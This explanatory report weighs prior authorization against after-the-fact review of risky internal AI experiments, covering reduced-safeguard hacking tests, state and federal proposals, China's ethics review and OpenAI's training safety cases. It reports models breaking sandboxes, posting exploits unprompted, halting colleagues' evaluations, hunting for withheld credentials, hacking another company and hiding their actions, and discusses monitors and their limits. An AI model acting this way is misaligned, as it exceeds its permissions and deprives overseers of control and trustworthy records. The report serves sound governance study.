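# Prior Authorization or Retrospective Review for Risky AI Experiments

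## What a risky AI experiment is and when it can be reviewed

Prior authorization is a rule that a company may not start an AI experiment until a named person or body has approved it. Under the main alternative, retrospective review, the company runs the experiment and people examine it afterwards through incident reports, audits, published risk reports or lawsuits. The debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They train, test and use their strongest models for weeks or months before the public gets access, and in 2026 some unreleased models broke into other organizations' computers during tests. Committees already approve research on human subjects in advance, and governments do the same for some work on dangerous pathogens. People disagree about whether the riskiest AI work needs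 similar approval.

Suppose a developer wants to know how well its new model can hack. The version meant for customers would refuse many of the requests, so the researchers take a "helpful-only" version, which has its refusals switched off, and let it attack practice machines for a few days. This is a reduced-safeguard test. Researchers run it because a model that declines half the tasks looks weaker than it is, and someone who stole the model and removed its refusals would get its full ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report on that model, describes the same practice in biology. The company ran its automated weapons-related evaluations on several versions, including one without safeguards, and reported the highest score.

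The company mostly decides who, if anyone, has to agree before the hacking test starts. California and New York have passed laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, that require a developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. But *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that the laws set no minimum standard for the plan. Neither state requires an official to approve a particular test.

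The hacking test is one example of a risky experiment. In this report, the term means an internal training run, test or use of a model that could cause serious harm outside the company, even if the company never sells the model.

### A model's life before release

Training produces the model's weights, the file of numbers that holds what it has learned, and from then on somebody can steal them. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, pointed out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that a company can end the danger from using a model internally by stopping that use, but stopping training does not end the risk of theft. The weights are still on the company's servers, and without strong security they remain a target.

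Models can also misbehave during training. Anthropic's staff reviewed transcripts from the training of Mythos Preview and found that the model had sometimes got around network restrictions, reached the internet and downloaded data that let it shortcut its task. It tried this in about five of every 10,000 training episodes and succeeded in about one. That rate is low, but a training run contains a great many episodes. According to Anthropic, the model used the access only to complete the task every time.

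Testing brings a different hazard, because researchers deliberately ask for dangerous behavior. In one Anthropic test, a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to break out of a sealed-off computer, or "sandbox", and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model used an exploit to gain broad internet access, and the researcher learned of its success from an unexpected email. The model also posted details of the exploit on several obscure but public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. It did not fully escape, because the sandbox was separate from the machines that held its weights. Other tests have done more damage outside the test environment. In one, in July 2026, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, hacked another company. Nolan (2026) reported the episode for Fortune in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*.

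The next stage is internal deployment, in which the company's own staff use the model for work such as writing code or doing research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the safety organization Apollo Research, defines it as making a system available only to the organization that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any model that does privileged work, such as generating training data or maintaining the company's core systems, even when customers can use the same model. The second definition seems better for judging risk, since a public model with extra permissions can do things inside the company that no customer could make it do.

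Those permissions may let an internal research model change experimental code and start training runs. Delaney and colleagues see two sources of danger. An employee or contractor might use a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests to plan a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or might copy the weights for a foreign government. The model itself might also act against its developer, for instance by sabotaging safety research, corrupting the training of its successor or copying its own weights to an outside machine.

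Anthropic's record of its early internal use of Mythos Preview contains a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it stopped every similar evaluation that colleagues were running. In another, it published internal code on a public site. It also searched computer memory for passwords and keys that staff had chosen not to give it, and sometimes found them. The company is "fairly confident" that the model was recklessly trying to finish assigned tasks and had no hidden goal. If so, the incidents are evidence of the danger of accidents, and only indirect evidence of the danger of a model with its own aims. However, a few early versions did try to conceal what they had done.

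The time between a model's first internal use and its public release varies a good deal between models. Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to internal use on February 24, 2026 and announced it six weeks later, on April 7. Delaney and colleagues write "at least six weeks", which leaves out the training that came before. Even in April, only selected partners got access, for defensive security work. The general public first got a model of this class fifteen weeks after internal use of Mythos Preview began, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 (the date given in its *Redeploying Fable 5*). OpenAI used and tested GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch in 2023. For GPT-5, the public record shows only that outside testers had three weeks with it.

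Some models may never leave this stage. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside the companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

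### Why rules tied to release come too late

Most product safety law works at the point of sale. Crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys protect the buyer, and these products pose little risk before they are sold. METR argued in 2025 that AI companies had borrowed this approach for a technology it does not fit. Testing before public release can stop customers from misusing a model, but it does not prevent theft in the months before, and it comes too late to prevent misuse by employees who are already using the model. METR compared AI to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where researchers and developers must have strong security long before anyone deploys the result.

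METR recommended that companies test for dangerous abilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use, and that they monitor internal use, disclose their policies and protect whistleblowers. It did not ask for a licensing system. Someone who accepts its entire diagnosis could still prefer review after the fact, provided the review covers the work done before release.

Stix and colleagues added a reason to expect the gap to grow. A model that can do AI research is worth most to the company that owns it, and selling access helps competitors catch up. Companies might therefore never release their strongest systems, and a rule that takes effect only on release would never apply to those systems. Apollo Research's summary of *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that in other hazardous fields, including work with toxins and new chemicals, the law governs how people handle a dangerous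 product before it reaches the market, even if it never does.

Whether existing AI law covers internal use depends partly on how one reads it. Stix and colleagues found that, in more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, the word "deploy" could usually be read to cover internal use. Kwon and Casper (2026) are less reassured in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. A federal bill they examined, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has no means of enforcement against a system that stays inside the company. The EU's AI Act exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do mention internal use, and call for a developer to review its protections when it decides to use a model "extensively" inside the company. But neither defines that word, so a hacking test that five researchers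 run over a weekend might not qualify.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Can Say No?* that release is the last of what may be hundreds of decisions about a model. By then the company has chosen which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. In this report, authorization therefore means approval before an experiment runs. A company could have an excellent procedure for approving product launches and still have no prior authorization in this sense.

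### Four choices in any review system

Anyone designing a review system has to decide when the review happens, who makes the decision, what triggers it, and whether work may proceed if the reviewer doesn't respond. Anthropic settled all four in February 2026, when it added a new check before the internal use of Mythos Preview.

The company had previously let staff use a new version as soon as its training results looked acceptable. This time it kept the model out of tools where the model could act on its own, such as the coding program Claude Code, for 24 hours and gave access only to a small testing group. Specialists in alignment (getting a model to behave as intended), security and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel. For example, they replayed a week of real coding requests from staff and tried to talk the model into stealing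 its own weights. They then wrote a single recommendation, which research leadership reviewed before lifting the block.

The review came after training but before wide internal use. The company's own managers made the decision, so this was internal approval. It would have been outside permission if a government agency or another independent body had decided. A jump in ability that staff had noticed during training triggered the review. The model stayed blocked by default until somebody lifted the block.

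The trigger is probably the hardest of these to write into a general rule. Anthropic's staff used their judgment about one model, but a regulator or a company's safety framework (its published policy tying levels of dangerous ability to required protections) needs a line that people can apply in advance. Kwon and Casper note that a new version of a product is a natural moment for a check. Inside a company, however, engineers may retrain a model and connect it to other systems week by week, so that it changes a great deal without officially becoming a new version.

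The default matters most when the reviewer is busy. American drug trials use both kinds of default. A company that wants to try a new drug on people files its plan with the Food and Drug Administration and may generally begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. The same trial also can't begin until an institutional review board, the committee that reviews research on human subjects, approves it. When reviewers are overworked, the first rule lets weak plans through and the second delays good ones.

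Anthropic's 24-hour check found no sign of coherent hostile goals, and the team recommended going ahead. By Anthropic's own account, the most concerning behavior came to light only later, through monitored internal use. The check missed it partly because of its design. The testers had only one day, which pushed them toward blatant failures, and they had not rehearsed on an earlier version. Other problems would make any advance review difficult. The bad behavior was rare and appeared in long working sessions, so finding it took many realistic sessions, and there were few to examine because only a few testers had access. Anthropic still judged the check worthwhile and said it would repeat it.

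### From approval to audit

There is a range of options between review before an experiment and review after it. At one end, the researchers in the hacking test write down what they plan to do and wait until somebody approves it. Under a slightly looser rule, they send notice and may start after a fixed number of days if nobody objects, much as with the drug trial plan. This is close to prior authorization if the recipient has the power to say no and the staff to read the notice. Otherwise, it is little more than a filing requirement.

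Review can also take place during an experiment, which starts without prior approval but under live monitoring that can stop it. OpenAI adopted such a rule in August 2026, after its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Automated tools must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or evaluation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). As with prior authorization, the default is to stop, but here the stop comes partway through the experiment. Up to an hour can pass between detection and pause, which is a long time for a model that works at machine speed, and that hour does not include any delay before the tools detect the activity. Some monitors also rely on a model's written-out reasoning, which research has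 shown does not always reflect what the model is doing.

The latest form of review is an audit or report after the experiment is over. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; the RAISE Act allows 72 hours. Review at this point cannot prevent the incident under review, but it can still do a lot of good. Anthropic found many of the Mythos Preview problems by scanning records of the model's work afterward, and it changed the training of later versions as a result.

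A company can combine these, as the 24-hour check followed by monitored use did. How much it should rely on early review depends on what can be undone. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over an irreversible decision is meaningful only if a person can prevent or constrain the decision beforehand. Theft of the weights is the clearest case, because the copies cannot be recovered after a later review. The hacking test is more mixed, because the company can halt it at any moment but cannot undo what the model has already done to someone else's server.

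## The case for permission from outside the company

The first argument for requiring outside permission is that some harm can't be undone. Suppose the model in the hacking test escapes from its practice network and wipes a hospital's records. Investigators could later work out what happened, and a court could award damages, but neither would undo the harm to patients treated without those records.

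Supporters of outside permission argue that although the company would suffer if the experiment went wrong, and so has good reason to be careful, it would bear only part of the loss. If the experiment goes well, the company gets a better model sooner, while the hospital gets nothing and had no say. The damages from a very large disaster might also exceed everything the company owns, in which case the threat of a lawsuit deters less than it should. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls liability a vital tool but thinks it is not enough on its own, because the incentives "do not line up".

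Competition adds to the problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and make the risks of AI more acute. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed a law that would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself adopted a wait of 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters story, links the gap to pressure from investors and the need to keep pace with rivals. If that is right, competition limits a company that favors 60 days for everyone to only 14 when it acts alone, as supporters of outside permission would predict. The shorter wait may instead reflect caution about a new policy, since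 Amodei describes it as an experiment that Anthropic may extend.

The November essay also contains evidence against the need for outside permission, because it shows that a frontier developer can sometimes restrain itself, at least temporarily. Anthropic postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to work on safeguards. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

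Supporters of outside permission doubt that anyone should rely on companies to block their own risky experiments. A manager who blocks an experiment may let a competitor take the lead, whereas an official can apply one rule to every company in the country without favoring any of them. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects "many huge problems" with a government power to block internal work. He supports it anyway because he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against benefits to themselves.

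The argument is about serious harm to people outside the company, so it doesn't justify requiring an official's approval for an experiment whose worst likely result is a wasted week of computing time.

### Belfield's steps toward preapproval

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield describes how a country might introduce outside permission gradually. He proposes four institutions. Three are international: an inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy, an agreement to control advanced chips, and a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models. The fourth is a domestic regulator, which would handle preapproval.

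The regulator's rules would apply to any company planning a training run above a certain amount of computing power. Belfield uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, which several governments and researchers had adopted or discussed and which is about five times his figure for GPT-4. He concedes that regulating dangerous abilities would be more direct. But developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and they know roughly how much computing power they will use before they begin. He expected the threshold to cover only a few companies, each making such a run once or twice a year.

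Belfield's first step is for the company to notify the government that it plans a large run, which the government cannot refuse. Officials would at least no longer learn about new models from public announcements. When Belfield wrote, an executive order from President Biden already required American companies to give similar notice, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Next, the company would have to submit a risk assessment before the run. Belfield suggests a safety case, like those for building and operating nuclear power plants. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. It would set out what the company expects the model to be able to do and how the company plans to protect the weights and test the model. Independent assessors could comment on the document, or outside auditors could do the assessment themselves.

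Only the last step is prior authorization. The run could not go ahead unless the regulator was satisfied that the risks were low. Belfield compares this with the approval regulators require for rocket launches and some high-risk biology. A practical advantage of this order is that officials would read several assessments before they had to rule on one.

He also explains why a company would comply. Frontier training needs huge numbers of advanced chips, and governments could allow only companies that accept oversight to accumulate them. Auditors of large data centers could receive anonymized usage reports and send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be busy with an undeclared run, which the government could halt.

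Belfield separates the check before training from what he calls release gate regulation. After training, independent testers would examine the model, and a regulator could decide whether the company may deploy it. The regulator could first ask for more tests or stronger protections. A model would go through two official checks, one before training and one before release.

The hacking test falls between them because it is neither a training run nor a release. At most, the regulator would see it as an item in the testing plan that the company filed months earlier. Switching off a finished model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train it, so the 10^26 threshold would not cover that either. Belfield wants strict security and independent evaluations throughout training, which would reduce the danger, but he does not propose separate approval for dangerous tests.

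The proposal also assumes, as Belfield openly says, that progress will keep depending on ever larger amounts of computing power in a few visible places. The scheme would be much less appealing if better algorithms let companies train dangerous models with less computing power, or if companies could spread training across many sites. Belfield is probably right that the risk assessment would add little work, since companies already plan such runs carefully. It is less clear that preapproval would be such a small burden, because the company would have to wait for an answer.

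### What the American proposals of 2026 would block

Most proposals that American lawmakers and companies discussed in 2026 concern the release of a model. Amodei's position changed during the year. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to airplanes and called for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration. Outside experts would test each model, and the government could block or reverse its release. He thought stricter measures might be necessary later, if AI came to resemble material for nuclear weapons more than airplanes.

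Anthropic (2026) published a legislative framework alongside that essay. It would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would publish a risk report at least every six months, covering any model in internal use that is substantially riskier than those they sell. An independent evaluator would review each report.

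The framework gives lawmakers several options for stopping a dangerous model. An agency could act if a company skipped a required report, hired an unqualified or biased evaluator, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe from the company's models "as deployed". It could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the company fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Since the framework elsewhere refers to models that a company "deploys internally", a ban on deployment might cover internal use. None of the remedies targets a training run, and in every case the agency acts after the company has done something wrong.

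A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that Politico published in October, set a higher bar. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), a judge could prohibit the release or use of a model only if it posed an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. This would help with a model that was about to cause a disaster, but it would do little about experiments whose danger was uncertain beforehand, which probably include most dangerous experiments. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

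Senators had meanwhile been negotiating their own bill. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September that the bill would let the government block the release of some advanced models, and that companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have.

Amodei's November plan goes further than all of these because it covers work inside the company. He wants a company to complete a risk assessment each time it begins training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators with roughly an employee's access would work inside each company. The government could block releases and "internal frontier training/deployments" that posed an unacceptable risk. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes another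 principle, under which a model that reached a given level of ability could not be trained further or deployed without matching improvements in safety and security.

The newest of these proposals is the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill published on December 4, 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. It would require independent safety testing before the systems it covers are "used or deployed", and would ban the most dangerous ones.

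| Proposal | Does it reach internal work? | Who decides? | What is the default? | How long is the wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield, final step | Yes, for training runs above a compute line | A government regulator | The run may not start without approval | Until the regulator decides |
| Anthropic, June framework | Partly: risk reports cover riskier internal models, and "deployment" may include internal use | An agency, perhaps only through a court | Work goes ahead unless the agency finds a violation | None |
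| Anthropic, October draft bill | Perhaps, through the word "usage" | A judge | Work goes ahead unless a catastrophe is imminent | None |
| Senate talks, September | No, the reported power is over releases | The government, with a challenge in federal court | Release goes ahead unless the government blocks it | None reported |
| Amodei, November plan | Yes, training and internal use | The government, through a set administrative process | Work goes ahead after a risk assessment unless the government blocks it; use of a much stronger model to improve its successors must wait | 60 to 90 days at first, for that use only |
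| Future of Life Institute, December bill | Yes, any covered system before its use | Independent testers | No use before testing; a ban on the most dangerous systems | Until testing is complete |

Amodei's plan would give the government only a veto, so a training run would go ahead if the agency were slow to respond. The 60-to-90-day wait holds work back automatically, but unless an agency extends it, it ends without anyone having to approve the work. It also applies only to using a new model to improve the abilities of later ones. Anthropic's own 14-day version, according to Parekh, still lets staff use the model for safety and security work, so they could run the hacking test on the first day.

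That exception makes sense, since people test a new model to find out whether to worry about it. But it also shows a difficulty for the Future of Life Institute's approach. A law that bans using a system before independent testing still requires someone to run the tests, and testing a new model with its refusals switched off is one of the riskier things to do with it. Such a law needs a separate rule for the tests, covering where they run and who may stop them.

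Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, used its forecasting model to estimate the effect of the proposed waiting period. In the model, a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months, though Lifland stresses that this estimate is very uncertain. A 14-day wait delayed it by about two weeks. Anthropic's six-week postponement of training delayed it by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. Häggström (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the 14 days are so inadequate that he is almost speechless, and he thinks the companies need to stop altogether.

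Some other bills would control dangerous AI without requiring anyone to approve experiments. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced in July, would make developers keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). That would help after a hacking test had gone wrong, provided someone noticed in time. A stricter bill from Senator Sanders would create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry and permanently ban artificial superintelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Developers could not apply for permission to do what the ban covers.

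None of these is law. Illinois has joined California and New York in regulating frontier developers, but its law also centers on transparency and reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks federal legislation could become more likely when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, although the White House may resist. Amodei's proposals have so far had a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

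### Ethics review in China

China already requires a committee to approve some AI research before it starts. The Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued trial measures on ethics review in 2023 that took effect that December. A university, institute or company that works in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if its research involves ethically sensitive matters. The committee needs at least seven members, including people with a background in ethics or law and at least one person from outside the organization.

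Researchers apply to the committee before they begin. It normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or turn it down, and it then checks on approved work at least once a year. In an emergency it should decide within 72 hours.

Some projects need a second review by experts whom a local or sectoral authority convenes. The list of these projects includes three kinds of AI work: systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behavior, emotions or health; algorithms that can mobilize public opinion; and highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health. The second review normally adds up to 30 days, so a listed project might wait about two months in total. That is roughly the shorter end of Amodei's proposed period, but here the project also needs approval before it can go ahead.

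In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft measures specifically for AI. The draft provided for specialized centers that could conduct reviews for other organizations. This could help a small company that has no suitable committee of its own.

The Chinese system combines internal approval with outside permission. Most projects go only to the organization's own committee, which has the same conflict of interest as any other part of the company. Outside experts review only the projects on a list, which reflects worries about public opinion and human health more than about models that break into computers. An ordinary hacking test might not need outside review. The written rules also don't show how often a committee at a leading AI company has refused a project. Still, they weaken the claim that only America's rivals would avoid advance review of AI research,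 since China has written such review into its rules.

### Expertise and capture

A regulator can only make good decisions if it understands what it is approving. In his June essay, Amodei acknowledged that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs and that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is hard to control. He gave this as the reason Anthropic had earlier asked only for transparency.

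The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who has written extensively about the Food and Drug Administration, wrote *An FDA for AI?* (2024) with Carson Ezell. They use the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a company must carry out certain experiments and the government decides whether to license the product based at least partly on the results. They doubt that simply copying the drug system would suit frontier AI. The product is hard to define because many people change and build on a model during its life. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some of the harms, and the harms may spread beyond the people who chose to use the product.

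These problems look different when the approval is for an experiment. A particular hacking test is easier to define than a general-purpose model because it involves one version, on known machines, for a few days. Containing harm is harder. Early drug trials expose a small number of volunteers, and a drug cannot spread to other patients by itself. A model with internet access can reach strangers during the test meant to show whether it is safe. Carpenter and Ezell think governments can learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better methods of testing, and they do not conclude that approval is hopeless.

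Lifland has a related worry, although he favors much stricter controls than Amodei does. He expects disputed judgment calls about which runs to block, because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would rather cap the computing power companies can use for AI research. An inspector could check such a cap without deciding how dangerous a particular model is.

One reply is that the company has to justify the experiment, and the regulator only has to find flaws in the justification. Outsiders can help with that. Anthropic's June framework suggests licensing evaluators, funding them from a common pool and assigning highly rated ones to companies at random, so that a developer cannot choose a lenient one. Parekh compares the evaluators whom Amodei wants inside the companies to bank supervisors. They would know far more than an official who reads a file. But Anthropic's own specialists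 missed the most worrying behavior of Mythos Preview in their 24-hour check, and an outside reviewer with the same time and tests would probably have missed it too.

The second worry is capture, in which an industry comes to control the agency meant to regulate it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is that a leading company wants rules its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Anthropic's framework partly addresses this, because its revenue and spending thresholds exempt small companies. But a company that grew past those thresholds would face established rivals who already knew the regulator well.

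Capture can also be less deliberate. Cofone (2026) argues in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that AI providers increasingly set the standards against which others measure their systems. An agency that had to approve hacking tests in its first year would almost certainly get its idea of a safe test from the companies, because few others have run one. Even an honest agency could therefore approve whatever the industry was already doing.

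But favorable treatment of big companies does not prove capture. In *Protection without Capture* (2004), Carpenter built a mathematical model of an agency that approves products, responds to public demand and learns as it goes. Early entrants and large, familiar firms can do better under such an agency even if no company has captured it. If a future regulator approved OpenAI's experiments faster than a newcomer's, the newcomer would be at a disadvantage, but that alone would not show whether OpenAI had captured the regulator.

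An administration could also use the power to punish a company it disliked or to help a friend. Amodei asks for protection against political favoritism and for a process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic's framework would require the agency to treat equally capable models alike and would give companies a fast appeal to the courts. The stricter version would let the agency act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. This would protect companies well, but it would also take away the judgment that supporters of outside permission want a regulator for.

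### Speech and administrative law

The US Supreme Court presumes that prior restraints, rules that make people get official permission before they speak, are unconstitutional. Requiring approval for AI research therefore raises the question of whether the research is speech.

The First Amendment sometimes protects computer code. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export license. A federal appeals panel held in 1999 that the licensing rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before there was a final ruling. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. The Supreme Court has never squarely decided whether the First Amendment protects running scientific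 experiments.

The best reply is that an experiment is mostly conduct. Breaking into someone's computer is a crime whatever the intruder hopes to learn, and a rule about when a company may let a model attack machines seems closer to a laboratory safety rule than to censorship. Under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the government may regulate partly expressive conduct if it has a substantial reason unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts expression no more than necessary. Training a language model is a harder case, because a company could argue that choosing texts and shaping what a model will say are forms of expression.

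The trigger for review therefore matters legally as well as technically. A threshold based on computing power is easier to defend in court because it doesn't depend on the content of a model's output, but it is a crude measure of danger. A threshold based on whether a model can produce instructions for making a pathogen is a better guide to risk, but it looks more like a rule about content. Requiring permission before publishing an experiment's results would be harder to defend than either threshold.

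When a licensing system does affect speech, the Supreme Court's decision in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) shows what safeguards it would need. Maryland had required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors. The Court held that the board must decide quickly and that, if it wanted to ban a film, it must go to court and prove its case there. Anthropic's option of requiring the agency to sue before imposing a remedy is similar.

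An agency also needs clear authority from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let an agency find a power of great economic and political importance in vague statutory language. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. A regulator therefore could not safely stretch an existing statute to cover AI experiments. If a new law gave the regulator power over "deployment" without defining the word, judges would decide whether it covered use inside the company.

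Court procedures are better suited to blocking a release than an experiment. A company usually plans a launch weeks ahead, so a judge can hear both sides before it happens. The hacking test may be over in a weekend, before the agency's lawyers can file a complaint. Anthropic's framework lets the agency impose a temporary remedy when a catastrophe is imminent, but the remedy would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency would also have to know about the test before it began, and the framework doesn't require the company to give notice.

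## The case for approval inside the company

If the researchers needed only their own managers' permission, they could have an answer about the hacking test the same afternoon. Supporters of internal approval also argue that nobody outside the company understands such a test well enough to judge it, and that outside review would spread secrets that are safer when few people know them.

A reviewer has to know how the model behaved in its latest training run, what the practice machines can connect to and which controls failed last week. The engineers know this but may not have written it down. OpenAI had to make many decisions that required this kind of knowledge after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. It stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed the paused work item by item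 to decide what could safely resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In mid-August much of the work on Astra, the company's next model, was still on hold. A government agency could have made those decisions only with its own engineers inside the company.

Speed matters because frontier developers run experiments constantly. Anthropic's check on Mythos Preview took 24 hours, while an ethics committee in China normally has 30 days to decide. Researchers waiting a month for each decision would probably run fewer tests, including tests meant to find dangers.

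The argument from secrecy is weaker. An honest application to run the hacking test would describe what an unreleased model can do and where the network around it might fail, which is information a thief would want. But regulators already handle secrets about nuclear plants and new drugs, and an inspector could read the application at the company's offices without taking a copy.

The company also has some reason to try to decide well, because its own computers are usually the first thing a badly contained model reaches. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models in its July tests, which it ran with reduced safeguards, compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. Still, the company's interest in protecting its own network is narrower than the public's interest, which includes everyone else's networks.

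### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI set out a detailed procedure for internal approval in guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Models at this stage often run code and use tools, so they can cause trouble before training is finished. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for a written safety argument before a reinforcement learning run continues.

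The idea of a safety case predates these guidelines. Belfield wanted a regulator to read one before a large training run. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. But much of the thinking about safety cases concerns deployment. For example, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats them as arguments about whether a system is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's guidelines ask for the argument earlier, when the model's final abilities are still unknown, so the argument has to rely partly on predictions.

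The training team begins the procedure by writing the case. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the team must explain how it will keep the model from learning bad behavior, how it will contain the model and how monitors will catch problems. For example, it should look for badly designed tasks that reward cheating, and for signs that the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. It should also keep records of what the model did in a form that nobody can alter later.

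Someone else then looks for flaws in the argument, makes a separate estimate of the risk, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. Suppose a run would improve a model's hacking, and its safety case relies on containment tests with last year's model. The dissenter could point out that the new model may get through barriers that stopped the old one. This step is useful because the people who write a safety case want their run to go ahead, and a busy executive who reads only their side may not notice what they left out.

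The case then goes to the research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom has a veto. Performance reviews for the leaders responsible for the run also cover the safety case and how those leaders respond to any incident.

After the run begins, staff have a fixed time to acknowledge an urgent alert. If nobody does, the run should pause automatically, whereas OpenAI's August rule left the pause to staff. Staff should also be ready to pause every affected run if they discover something that undermines its safety case, such as a new hole in the containment. Approval can therefore lapse partway through a run.

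Internal oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee, should be able to read the safety case, and auditors should have enough access to check its claims. If the case describes a network as sealed, for instance, an auditor should be able to inspect that network.

Developers use models to generate training data and to grade other models, so a model that has learned bad behavior can pass it on even if its run is stopped. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that, under the guidelines, OpenAI also wants its staff to be able to trace every such use and remove the effects.

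Much of the procedure was still a goal when OpenAI published it. The company wrote that safety documentation "should be required" and called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that safety cases would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behavior that is difficult to predict. It was still working on a framework to codify the practices. According to 卜, OpenAI was adopting the recommendations internally and expected them to change in the following weeks.

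OpenAI had firmer rules for monitoring and stopping a run than for deciding whether to start one. By August it required its new monitoring for reinforcement learning, and for evaluations in which models use tools, on every model at least as capable as one called Sol. On November 18 it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out protections for research, internal deployment and public release. By then it trained models without an internet connection, and the work stopped automatically if monitors detected that a model had got online. It could also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

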